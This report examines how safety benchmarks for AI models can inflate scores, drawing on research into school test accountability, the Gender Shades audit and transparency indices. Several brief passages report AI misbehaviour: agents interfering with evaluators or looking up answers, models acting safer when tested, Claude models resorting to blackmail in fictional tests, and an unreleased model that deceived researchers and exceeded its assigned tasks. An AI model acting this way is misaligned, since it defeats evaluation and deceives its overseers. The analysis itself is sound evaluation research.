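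The developer in the top row has done nothing wrong, and its model is a good deal safer. The 18 points of inflation come from treating a result on two elements as if it covered all five. If the developer advertised "30 points better on weapons and fraud", the claim would be true in the top and middle rows but false in the bottom row, where the real improvement is 10 points. The model in the middle row is still safer than it was, despite the slippage. Truthfulness, privacy and care for suicidal users would each have to fall by more than 20 points to outweigh the gains on weapons and fraud.

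### When measured work displaces unmeasured work

The weights framework doesn't explain why the three omitted elements would decline. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied that question with a model in which a principal, such as an employer, rewards an agent who has several tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main illustration is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. They assume that she would teach some of both without a bonus, because people enjoy a certain amount of work. The bonus makes her put more effort into basic skills, until the extra pay no longer justifies more effort. She still teaches higher-order thinking only until another hour would be a burden, and she reaches that point sooner if test preparation has tired her.

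The school therefore has to set the benefit of more basic skills against the loss of thinking skills. Apart from an adjustment for measurement error and for the teacher's dislike of risk, the best reward for a unit of basic skills is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the school of one more unit of work on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of one more unit on thinking skills. C₁₂ is how much the teacher's cost of an extra unit of work on thinking skills rises when she adds a unit on basic skills, and C₂₂ is how much it rises when she adds a unit on thinking skills. She therefore drops C₁₂ / C₂₂ units of work on thinking skills for each unit she adds on basic skills.

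Suppose both kinds of work are worth 10 per unit. If the teacher drops 0.4 units of unrewarded work for every unit of rewarded work she adds, the best reward is 6 per unit. If she drops a full unit, the best reward is zero. If the tasks help each other, perhaps because pupils who read fluently are easier to teach to think, rewarding one increases both, and the school should pay more than 10.

In an extreme version of the model, each unit of effort spent on one task takes a unit away from the other, and the unmeasured task is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a builder remodeling a house. The owner can measure whether the work is finished on time but not how carefully it is done. Any bonus for speed would draw all the builder's effort away from careful work, so the owner does best to pay a fixed price.

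For a developer, the "bonus" is whatever it gains from customers, journalists and regulators by scoring well. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, work on dangers the benchmark omits will suffer if it competes with work on the benchmark. The two are likely to compete when a fixed safety team has to divide its time, or when training an AI model to refuse more makes its replies colder toward people in distress. They are less likely to compete when the developer can hire more staff, or when a better training method improves everything at once. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A developer could therefore have a separate team for dangers that no benchmark covers, and not judge that team by scores.

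Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) apply the model to AI benchmarks in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*. A designer chooses the weight of each item, and a lab then divides its effort among pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With only one item and one kind of effort, the best weight is xw / (x + rs), where w is the item's value to society, x is how easily the lab can improve on it, s is the noise in the measurement, and r is the lab's aversion to risk. Noise lowers the best weight because labs are reluctant to invest in improvements that may not show up in the score. The weight is close to w when the item is measured precisely, but only half of w when rs is as large as x.

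Haupt and colleagues also used a family of small models to estimate how efficiently each training method raised performance on items from several general benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning was the most efficient method for half of the items, reinforcement learning for a third, and pretraining for only 14%. They conclude that scoring by a plain average steers labs toward problems that fine-tuning can fix. They based each item's value on workers' preferences about automation and did not consider safety, so the finding may not carry over to safety benchmarks.

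*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models a leaderboard as a contest in which developers divide their investment among capabilities. A shared ranking can lead them all to invest in the same capabilities, but a developer with an unusual strength may do better by specializing in it.

### How developers can do the same things

A developer reallocates when it shifts safety data toward the risks that benchmarks score. If it has a budget of 100,000 training conversations, it might move 30,000 from privacy and mental health to weapons and fraud. The new data doesn't have to resemble any benchmark item, and the model may become as good at refusing weapons requests as its score implies.

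Coaching a model means training it on the format of the items or the preferences of the grader. If every item is one blunt request in English, the developer can train on thousands like it, and the model may learn little about disguised requests. Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher on the scoring guides for written answers: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." Similarly, a language model that grades replies to suicidal users might pass any reply with an apology and a helpline number. Reinforcement learning on those grades would train a chatbot to recite both, whether or not it had understood the person.

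Preparation can inflate a score without anyone intending it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues that an agent trained to maximize a score will look for any action that raises it. If looking up the answer or interfering with the evaluator is easier than doing the intended task, the agent may do that instead, without being told to cheat.

Coaching is easier when a test is predictable. Neal (2013) explains in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* why school tests are predictable by design. Test makers need some old items to compare one year's pupils with the next year's, so a fifth or more of a test often comes from the year before. They also favor question styles that have worked well in trials. These practices make scores more reliable when the stakes are low, but help teachers coach when the stakes are high. A fixed safety benchmark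 is even more predictable because it reuses all of its items every time.

Training on a benchmark's own items is the equivalent of handing out the answers. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of this training a developer would need to take first place on two leaderboards of general ability. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on that task to the maximum and changes nothing else. On one leaderboard, with 4,507 models and 24 tasks, the median model would have to train on 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged raw scores, but on 22 if it averaged the share of rivals that a model beats on each task. A benchmark maker can therefore make this cheating take more work by changing the scoring formula, without writing new items.

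A developer can also raise its score without changing the model, by choosing which results to report. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of responses, had an undisclosed policy that let a few favored companies test many versions privately and release only the best. This inflates the score, as in the earlier example of ten equally safe checkpoints, where the luckiest scored two points too high.

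### Gaming, accident and honest improvement

A developer can report an inflated score without being dishonest. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that most of the embedding models it examined, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, had reported scores above their median across a range of prompts. The paper compares this to p-hacking, in which scientists try several analyses and publish the one that worked, and adds that a developer may have reported the prompt that did best during development.

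Accidental exposure to a test is also hard to define. Benchmark items can slip into training data unnoticed, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that a model may also benefit from general information that points to the right answer. For a safety benchmark, this could be a blog post about which requests models are supposed to refuse on the benchmark. Gordienko and colleagues distinguish training on benchmark data from what other researchers call "training on the test task", in which developers use their knowledge of the tasks to choose training data that contains no test items. Such training could be coaching or sensible preparation, depending on whether the model improves at anything else.

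Tests are meant to encourage some kinds of preparation. Koretz lists three responses that supporters of school testing hope for: more teaching time, harder work and more effective methods. A developer might likewise respond to a poor fraud score by spending more on safety, or by finding a training method that helps the model recognize fraud in any language or disguise. The formula for inflation doesn't include motives, so if the developer's fraud score rises by 10 points and its performance on unfamiliar fraud requests also rises by 10, there is no inflation on that element, even if it did the work purely for publicity.

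Researchers disagree about how often preparation inflates scores in practice. Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, rejects the view that high stakes cause teaching to the test and thereby inflate scores. He traces that view to a scandal in the 1980s, when a doctor named John Cannell discovered that every state using certain national tests claimed to be above the national average. Cannell blamed cheating by educators. The remedy depends on the cause, because keeping items secret is a good defense against cheating but a poor one against reallocation, which requires only a rough idea of what the test covers.

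There is also some evidence against widespread score inflation in AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities once from benchmarks that at least one leading lab had reported, and once from benchmarks that none had. It found no statistically significant sign that labs were optimizing for particular benchmarks or reporting scores selectively. But the comparison could easily miss a real effect, because a lab can report a benchmark without having trained toward it, and training for one benchmark can raise scores on similar unreported ones. The study also concerned capability rather than safety.

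Inflated scores can still be useful for ranking. Neal gives the example of the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Applicants spend a lot of time and money on test-taking tricks, but if the strongest applicants learn the tricks at least as easily as the others, the exam still ranks them correctly. A customer who only wants the safest of five chatbots could also rely on the scores if every developer had inflated its own by the same amount. But Koretz reports that inflation in schools varies systematically with the kinds of pupils and schools. And a regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot refuses 95% of dangerous requests needs the score itself to be accurate, even if the ranking is correct.

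## What happened when schools were judged by test scores?

In the 1980s many American school districts began publishing test scores and judging their schools by them. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made every state do so and set penalties for schools that fell short. Scores usually rose. To find out how much of the rise came from pupils learning more, researchers compared it with results on an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody had prepared for.

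The usual audit test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal program that began in 1969. In each state it tests about 1,750 pupils per subject and grade, across about 100 schools. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the program can cover much more of a subject than an ordinary exam. It reports no scores for individual schools, so principals have little reason to prepare for it, but state results are public. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, therefore describe NAEP's stakes as low rather than absent.

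### A district that changed its test

One of the earliest detailed comparisons, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), used a different audit test. It studied a large, poor city district that the researchers had promised not to name. The district used commercial multiple-choice tests and published each school's median result. In 1987 it replaced a test the researchers call Test C with one they call Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

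The table shows the median school's mathematics score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for a pupil in the seventh month of third grade.

| Year and test | Median school's score |
|---|---|
| 1986, Test C (last year as the district's test) | 4.25 |
| 1987, Test B (first year as the district's test) | 3.7 |
| 1990, Test B | 4.3 |
| 1990, Test C (given by the researchers) | 3.83 |

Scores fell by about half a school year when Test B replaced Test C, and by 1990 they had recovered. But scores on Test C, which teachers no longer prepared pupils for, had fallen by about four months. The publishers had set the two tests' scales with national samples from different years. After correcting for that, the researchers estimated that the median school scored about six months lower on Test C than on Test B, and one school scored more than three years lower. Among pupils who took both tests,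 the median pupil ranked at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

The results for reading were less consistent. Scores on Test C had fallen by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did about equally well on Tests B and C. Its reading score on Test B had risen by only a month since 1987, so there was little gain to inflate.

Pupils might have done worse on Test C because they didn't bother with a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official test. The two sets of scores differed by no more than a month of schooling, so the pupils were evidently willing to try. A change in the pupil population was also unlikely to explain the lower scores, because the share of minority pupils had hardly changed on average.

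The researchers then wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions. These are harder, so they used results from two other districts to put the new test on Test B's scale. Pupils in the original district still scored lower on the new test than on Test B, by 15 percentile points in mathematics and 7 in reading.

What the pupils had learned for Test B carried over to new questions in the same style, but much of it did not help them on other tests of the same subject. A benchmark maker who checks for inflated scores by writing more questions in the same style could therefore miss the inflation.

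### Kentucky, Texas and the national pattern

Kentucky promised teachers money for better results on its new state test, according to Education Week (1998), and scores rose sharply. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron used NAEP for comparison to investigate how much of the rise was real. Neal lists their work among the studies in which results on a high-stakes test diverged from those on a low-stakes test of the same subject. In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), Kentucky's teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

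Kentucky's fourth-graders did later improve in reading, scoring higher on NAEP in 1998 than in 1994. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher checked whether the state had produced the gain by excluding more pupils with disabilities. He compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's reading test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

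The stakes were higher in Texas, where pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school and the results affected the evaluations, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) measured gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.25 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

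From 1994 to 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the Texas state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on racial group. On NAEP, the national test, they rose by only 0.13 to 0.15, about as much as in the rest of the country. In mathematics, fourth-graders' NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 from 1992 to 1996, well above the national gain, but their state test scores rose even more. Texas children had improved at mathematics, but by less than their state scores indicated.

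The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between Black and white pupils. The gap shrank on the state test, and the state's education commissioner celebrated the progress of minority pupils. But on NAEP, the gap in fourth-grade reading grew slightly, to a full standard deviation, about twice its size on the state test. Part of the difference between the tests may have come from strong pupils reaching the top of the state test's scale, where their scores could not rise further.

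Klein and colleagues also examined scores from about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, who took the state test and three other tests within a few weeks. Schools that did well on one of the three other tests usually did well on the other two (school averages correlated at 0.71 to 0.88). But a school's average on the state mathematics test had almost no relation to its average on the other mathematics test (0.02). For individual pupils the correlation was 0.46, so the state test did measure some mathematics. Its scores probably also reflected differences between schools, such as how heavily each one prepared its pupils for the test. The researchers warn that 20 schools from one part of Texas may not represent the state.

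Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* replies that pupils will improve more on a test that follows their state's curriculum than on a general one. That could explain part of the Texas gap. Gains on the state curriculum might be real, but a reader could still mistake them for gains in mathematics as a whole. The reply is weaker against the 1991 study, because Test C had been the district's own chosen test four years earlier.

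Comparisons across more states point in the same direction. The table gives changes measured in standard deviations. The last row comes from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), and Ho and Polikoff report the others.

| Where and when | State tests | NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Four states, mathematics, 1992–2003 | +0.09 a year | +0.05 a year |
| Four states, reading, 1992–2003 | +0.06 a year | +0.02 a year |
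| 26 states, 2003–2005 | +0.12 in two years | +0.03 in two years |
| New York, eighth-grade mathematics, 2005–2009 | more than +0.5 in four years | less than +0.1 in four years |
| 50 states and Washington, D.C., 2009–2024 | +0.046 every two years | −0.005 every two years |

The estimate for 2009–2024 leaves out the pandemic and uses state results only from periods when a state kept its test unchanged. State tests and NAEP largely agreed about which states were improving faster, with an estimated correlation of 0.74 to 0.83. But the state tests showed about 0.05 standard deviations more progress every two years than NAEP did, which would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation over a decade. Score inflation is one possible cause, but reardon and colleagues don't try to separate it from others, such as real progress on material that only the state tests cover.

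### What schools did to raise scores

Schools moved teaching time from untested subjects to tested ones. Within the tested subjects, teachers spent lessons on practice tests, techniques for particular kinds of question, and content they expected on the test. Ho and Polikoff find ample evidence of these practices under recent accountability policies.

Schools also had reason to concentrate on pupils who were close to passing. No Child Left Behind judged a school by the share of its pupils who scored above a "proficient" line, so a school got credit for lifting a pupil just over the line but none for bringing a very weak pupil halfway to it. Ho and Polikoff give the example of a school with 100 pupils, 50 of them proficient, and a target of 75%. The law also accepted a 10% reduction in the number of pupils below the line, so this school needed only five more proficient pupils. California's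 allowance for statistical error cut that number to two.

Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach found in 2010 that accountability mainly benefited pupils near the passing mark. Other researchers have looked for the same pattern in achievement data and not found it, so it may depend on the place or the accountability rules.

Some schools changed who took the test. In Texas in the 1990s, higher-performing schools moved weak pupils into categories exempt from testing, such as special education. David Deming and colleagues found that accountability harmed the later outcomes of pupils at these schools, and attributed the harm to this reclassification.

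Some teachers cheated. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's test results for unusual patterns that a teacher can leave by altering pupils' answer sheets. They estimated that about 5% of teachers had probably cheated. In Atlanta, a court convicted 11 educators of racketeering after a cheating scandal.

### What pupils gained

The best evidence that accountability helped pupils also comes from NAEP. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that had accountability systems before No Child Left Behind with states that introduced them because of it. If the law worked, scores should have risen further above their earlier trend in the second group. They did in elementary-school mathematics, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, although effects in other grades and subjects ranged down to zero. Coaching for a state test can't easily explain a gain on NAEP.

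Studies comparing schools just above and just below the cut-off for a bad rating found benefits in North Carolina, Wisconsin and Kentucky, roughly none in Louisiana and Michigan, and none or slight harm in New York State. The Texas study by Deming and colleagues followed pupils into adulthood. At schools in danger of a "Low Performing" label, accountability raised test scores, and the pupils were later more likely to finish college and earned more at age 25.

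Ho and Polikoff conclude that holding schools accountable often raises average achievement, especially in mathematics and the early grades, but has done little to close gaps between groups. They are more positive than the National Research Council, which reported in 2011 that effects on low-stakes tests were generally small and often close to zero. This is partly because Ho and Polikoff think a gain of 0.2 standard deviations is large enough to be worth having. They can also draw on newer studies.

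Who is held accountable seems to matter. Exams that pupils had to pass to graduate did not raise achievement and slightly increased dropout rates. The Obama administration's push to evaluate individual teachers, partly by test scores, had no effect on achievement nationally.

Publishing schools' results helped less than also attaching consequences to them. By 2002, about 20 states issued report cards on schools but neither rewarded nor punished them for the results. Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond found that these states did not see the same improvement as states with consequences. This may be partly because parents often didn't look at the results. Few looked at California's public dashboard, for example. But publicity did have some effect. In another study, families paid more to live near a school rated A than near one rated B.

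### Did cheating cause the inflation?

Richard Phelps, who has long defended standardized testing, argues that lax security inflates scores whatever the stakes, and that researchers have been wrong to blame high stakes. *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) re-examines the scandal in which every state claimed to be above the national average. Phelps calls a test "high stakes" only if law or regulation attaches consequences to the result, such as losing a diploma or a job. By that standard, all but one of the tests in the scandal had low stakes. Districts bought them from publishers and gave them without outside supervision. Administrators could read the questions in advance, reuse the same form for years, allow extra time and score the answers themselves.

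He also objects that the 1991 study did not name the district or the tests, and that studies of this kind leave out other possible causes. In a later comment in the Nonpartisan Education Review, he adds that experiments on coaching have found only modest effects, too small to explain large inflation.

The parallel form in the 1991 study is strong evidence against this explanation, at least for that district. If teachers had leaked the official questions or corrected the answer sheets, pupils should have done noticeably worse on new questions, but they did about as well. Practice on the official test might have hidden a small drop, and the sample was small, but the gap between Test B and Test C was 16 percentile points. Experiments on coaching may also be a poor guide to a school that spends much of the year preparing for a test.

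The Texas evidence doesn't settle what caused the gap between results on the state test and NAEP. Teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, while trained consultants, who could be employees of the local district, gave NAEP. Differences in security could have widened the gap. Pupils could not simply have memorized the answers, because Texas wrote new questions each year, though these closely resembled the old ones. Cheating at the rate Jacob and Levitt estimated for Chicago would have been too rare to explain the gap. If 5% of classes cheated, they would have had to raise their scores by four standard deviations to add 0.2 standard deviations to the state average. That would put an average pupil above 99.99% of others. But Jacob and Levitt's method could have missed subtler forms of help.

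Phelps thinks the cheating happened because administrators could advertise higher scores as evidence of their own performance, but his definition of stakes excludes this motive. If stakes include anything a school or its leaders gain or lose from a score, these tests had stakes, and the scandal shows that publicity can be enough to inflate scores when security is poor. Hanushek and Raymond's finding suggests that publicity is less effective at improving schools. The two findings come from different tests and decades, but together they are a warning for safety benchmarks, which mostly offer developers good or bad publicity.

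### How far the comparison with schools goes

In this comparison, a developer is like a school and its model is like a pupil. The differences between schools and developers suggest that developers can distort scores more easily, but also that outsiders can detect the distortion with less effort.

States choose the tests their schools take, and No Child Left Behind required schools to test at least 95% of each group of pupils so that they could not leave out weak ones. An AI developer, however, can omit a poor result from its system card or report a more flattering benchmark. Developers also have no equivalent of NAEP, since none of the laws on AI testing described earlier requires them to take a common test.

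Retraining a model is also much easier than retraining a school. A state has to work through principals and teachers to change what pupils learn, and its influence weakens along the way. Ho and Polikoff report that instruction still matched official standards poorly after decades of pressure, although the match had improved. A developer can train a model directly on any test item, or on thousands of imitations, until it passes, and every copy of the model will pass too. This control should also make beneficial responses to a benchmark faster and more thorough than in schools.

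Safety benchmark scores could also become distorted sooner than school test scores did. In the 1991 study, mathematics scores took up to three years to recover after the test changed. A developer can test every checkpoint and release a new model within months, while the benchmark's items stay the same.

Many developers run public benchmarks on their own models under much the same conditions that Phelps criticizes in schools. They can read the items in advance, repeat the test as often as they like and score the answers themselves. Benchmarking may involve both weak security and pressure to score well, so benchmark makers don't need to decide whether Phelps is right about the main cause of score inflation in schools.

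Another difference is that school tests measure ability, while safety benchmarks mostly measure conduct. Pupils can't solve an equation just because they know someone is watching, but a model that knows how to make a poison could refuse to explain it during a test and explain it to a user the next day. A restaurant kitchen inspection may be a closer comparison in this respect, since the cooks can wash their hands just because the inspector is there.

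A model is much easier to audit than a school system. NAEP has to recruit thousands of pupils and can ask each only a few questions. Even so, reardon and colleagues estimate that more than half of the variation between states in two-year NAEP score changes is noise. Anyone with access to a model can ask it thousands of new questions, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier questions don't affect its answers. Researchers can also compare old and new versions of a model on the same day, if the developer keeps both available.

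The harm from neglect may also be easier for AI developers to repair than for schools. Pupils who miss a year of science because their school is drilling them in reading may never catch up. A developer that has neglected privacy can work on it in the next version, though that won't help people whose information the current model has already revealed. A developer can also expand its safety team to cover more areas, while a school has to fit every subject into a day of fixed length.

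Developers can also learn about some failures quickly. Deming and colleagues had to wait until pupils were 25 to measure the effect on their earnings. A company with millions of users may hear within days that its chatbot is giving dangerous medical advice, and it can lose customers even if its benchmark score is high. That should limit score inflation for common and visible harms, but it gives much less protection against rare ones, such as help with a biological weapon, where the first clear sign of a failure could be an attack.

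## Do developers change their models after a safety measurement is published?

The clearest case of a published measurement changing AI products is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. All three made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. Within seven months of learning the results, all three companies had released new versions that made far fewer of those mistakes.

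The evidence on language models is thinner, and some of it suggests that developers pay little attention to published benchmarks.

### The Gender Shades audit

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark because the usual collections of faces contained too few people with darker skin. The share was only about 5% in some collections, so a product could fail on most darker-skinned women and still get a high score. The new benchmark used photographs of members of parliament, of whom about 45% were women and about 46% had darker skin.

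The audit covered IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. Buolamwini and Gebru ran the tests in May 2017 and sent all three companies their paper on December 19, with the company names left out. The names became public in February 2018, when *The New York Times* reported the results.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos. The table compares results for four groups: darker- and lighter-skinned women and men. The gap is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across these groups.

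| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

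The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 percentage points at IBM and 30.4 points at Megvii, with Microsoft in between. In August 2018, Amazon's product still misclassified 31.37% of these women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%.

IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and Microsoft described how it had changed its training data and testing. Megvii said less in English than either company, but its error rate for darker-skinned women fell the most. A company's public statements are therefore a poor guide to how much it has changed its product.

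A developer's own test results can be a poor guide to how good its product is. IBM rebuilt the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the photographs on which its software was more than 99% confident.

### Why the audit's effect is uncertain

The table does not show that companies fix a problem because someone names them, since Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos and could not tell how much either had improved. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 50% in 2017, it fell by about 19 points without anyone naming the company, slightly more than IBM's did. If the rate was 32%, it hardly fell at all.

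Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after news that police were using its technology, and Kairos because it had joined the public debate about Gender Shades. Kairos's chief executive had written an article on the subject, so the company knew about the problem although the audit had not covered its product. Both companies could read about the audit, and if either improved its product as a result, comparing them with the companies the audit named understates the effect of publication.

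The three named companies also had advance notice. IBM released its new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii released theirs after about 190. If those days are counted from the December notice, IBM's version came out about two weeks after its name became public. Two weeks is very little time to collect data, retrain a product and test it, so IBM had probably started earlier. The private warning alone might have prompted the change, although IBM also knew that publication was coming.

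Another doubt, which Raji and Buolamwini accept, is that the products may have improved more on this benchmark than on other faces. The researchers did not give the photographs to any company, but their paper contained enough detail to rebuild the collection, as IBM did. Later government tests found large racial differences in related face recognition tasks.

Three companies fixed the same weakness within months of hearing about it, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The audit very probably sped up the improvement, though we can't tell from the data by how much.

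The companies also had good reason to fix this flaw, because reducing errors on darker-skinned women made their products more accurate overall without making them less accurate on lighter-skinned men. A benchmark that rewards a chatbot for refusing requests may have less influence, because refusals can annoy customers.

### Three rounds of transparency scores

Gender Shades had a single follow-up, whereas researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies three times on how much they disclose about their models. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was explicitly intended to encourage companies to share more. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing how much computing power it used to train its model. The scores measure what a developer publishes rather than how its model behaves, but they can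 help show whether developers respond to public scoring at all.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers' own searches | Original 100 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports from the companies | Same 100 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from 7 companies, searches for 6 | 55 new, 36 reworked, 9 unchanged |

Earlier public scoring was probably not the main cause of the rise in transparency scores in 2024. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that all eight developers from the first round had improved, by an average of 19 points. Following Raji and Buolamwini's example, they compared these eight with the six developers they were scoring for the first time, which averaged only one point less. If an earlier public score had been the main cause of the rise,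 the eight should have been well ahead.

A change in method explains much of the increase. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information. In 2024 they asked each company to report on every indicator and then published the reports, so companies could earn points for facts they had never released. These new disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score. Participation was also voluntary. The researchers approached 19 companies, and five did not take part, including two from the first round. Newcomers may also have learned from the 2023 edition what the researchers were looking for.

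Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the Index probably contributed to the improvement. This is hard to dispute for disclosure, since companies wrote the new reports specifically for the Index. But a better score on this kind of measurement doesn't imply any change in training. The developer AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 to 75 with the same model it had in 2023, and OpenAI, which also kept the same model, gained one point.

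Companies also tended to satisfy the easier indicators. Of the 14 developers, 12 described their models' risks, but only four earned the point for evaluating intentional harm, such as using a model to spread disinformation.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score fell to 41. Stricter rules may explain much of the drop. Earlier editions gave a point for almost any clear description of what a model could do, while the new one requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically trained for. Half as many companies filed reports as in 2024, and the researchers had to search for information on those that didn't.

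Four of the large companies filed reports in both years. Amazon lost 2 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. The stricter rules probably don't explain all of Meta's fall, because they applied to all four companies. Some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model, but did not do so in 2025.

Disclosure about security also improved. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the Index with prompting some of these disclosures. An earlier study of 16 companies that had made security promises to the US government found that 11 had published nothing about keeping them.

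Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a high one. If so, public scoring mostly puts pressure on developers near the bottom. The next edition could test this by showing whether the two lowest scorers, xAI and the image company Midjourney, improve after receiving their first scores in 2025.

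### What developers and benchmark makers report

Microsoft credited Gender Shades with changing its training, but similar statements from language-model developers about outside benchmarks are harder to find. The closest recent example is Anthropic, which worked on new training methods after its own published tests showed that Claude models would use blackmail in fictional scenarios. Since Anthropic ran those tests itself, it might have done the same work without publishing them.

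Silence from other developers is weak evidence that benchmarks have no influence, because a developer could retrain a model in response to a poor score and outsiders might never know. Most of these developers reveal little about their training. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies listed the safety measures they had added after pretraining, and only five explained which risk each measure was for.

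The interviews by Li and colleagues suggest that published safety benchmarks have limited influence. The five benchmark makers said benchmarks should ideally guide progress and let people compare models across the industry, but they often didn't know whether anyone used theirs. That was true even of the two who had worked with clients. One had planned to keep improving his benchmark but lost the incentive because he heard so little about its use. Participants who worked in industry relied on internal tests, which they could keep adapting as they learned from users.

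Five interviewees are too few to show how common any of this is. Their specialties included mental health, bias and toxicity. None named weapons or deception as a focus, and developers may pay more attention to benchmarks on those subjects. It is also hard for a benchmark maker to know who uses a public benchmark, since a developer can download it and train toward it without telling anyone. Li and colleagues warn that interviewees may want to seem competent, and describing a sophisticated internal system probably sounds more competent than admitting to chasing a public score.

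For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed a larger group about AI benchmarks in general. Of the 19 participants, eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. The researchers found that a low score was more likely to stop a model than a high score was to get it approved. One participant said a very bad result could end a project.

Another participant, who developed benchmarks for safety features, said that when a score dropped, colleagues looked for the cause and sometimes found a mistake or an overly aggressive change. They then tried to substitute another checkpoint before the release. In this case a benchmark did affect which model people received, but it was an internal one, because the company defined safety by its own policy and considered public benchmarks unsuitable.

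Other participants had seen much weaker effects. A software developer said people made small code changes because of benchmarks, but he had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of one. Several people who worked on products or policy thought public benchmarks were too far removed from real use to settle important decisions.

Researchers cared much more about public scores. One said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. Benchmarks could therefore influence commercial models indirectly, if academics develop safety methods to raise a public score and companies later adopt those methods. Neither set of interviews covered whether this happens.

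Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 U.S. residents, including a nurse and a venture capitalist, whom they found through professional contacts, social media and recommendations from other participants. The interviews took place in September 2024, before California's law and the European code existed, so benchmarks may matter more to the largest developers now than these interviews suggest.

### High stakes without publication

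Internal tests can lead a developer to cancel a release. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short on safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). In internal testing the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

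OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Giving that up is a bigger sacrifice than any developer is known to have made because of a poor score on a public safety benchmark.

High stakes could therefore cause the same problems inside a developer as they do in schools. Staff who want their model to pass have a reason to train it toward the internal test, and outsiders can't check for score inflation if they have never seen the items. But a developer has two advantages over a public benchmark maker. It can replace its items whenever it likes, and it can check the training data to see whether the model was trained toward the test. Whether it does either depends on how much its managers want to know if the scores are inflated.

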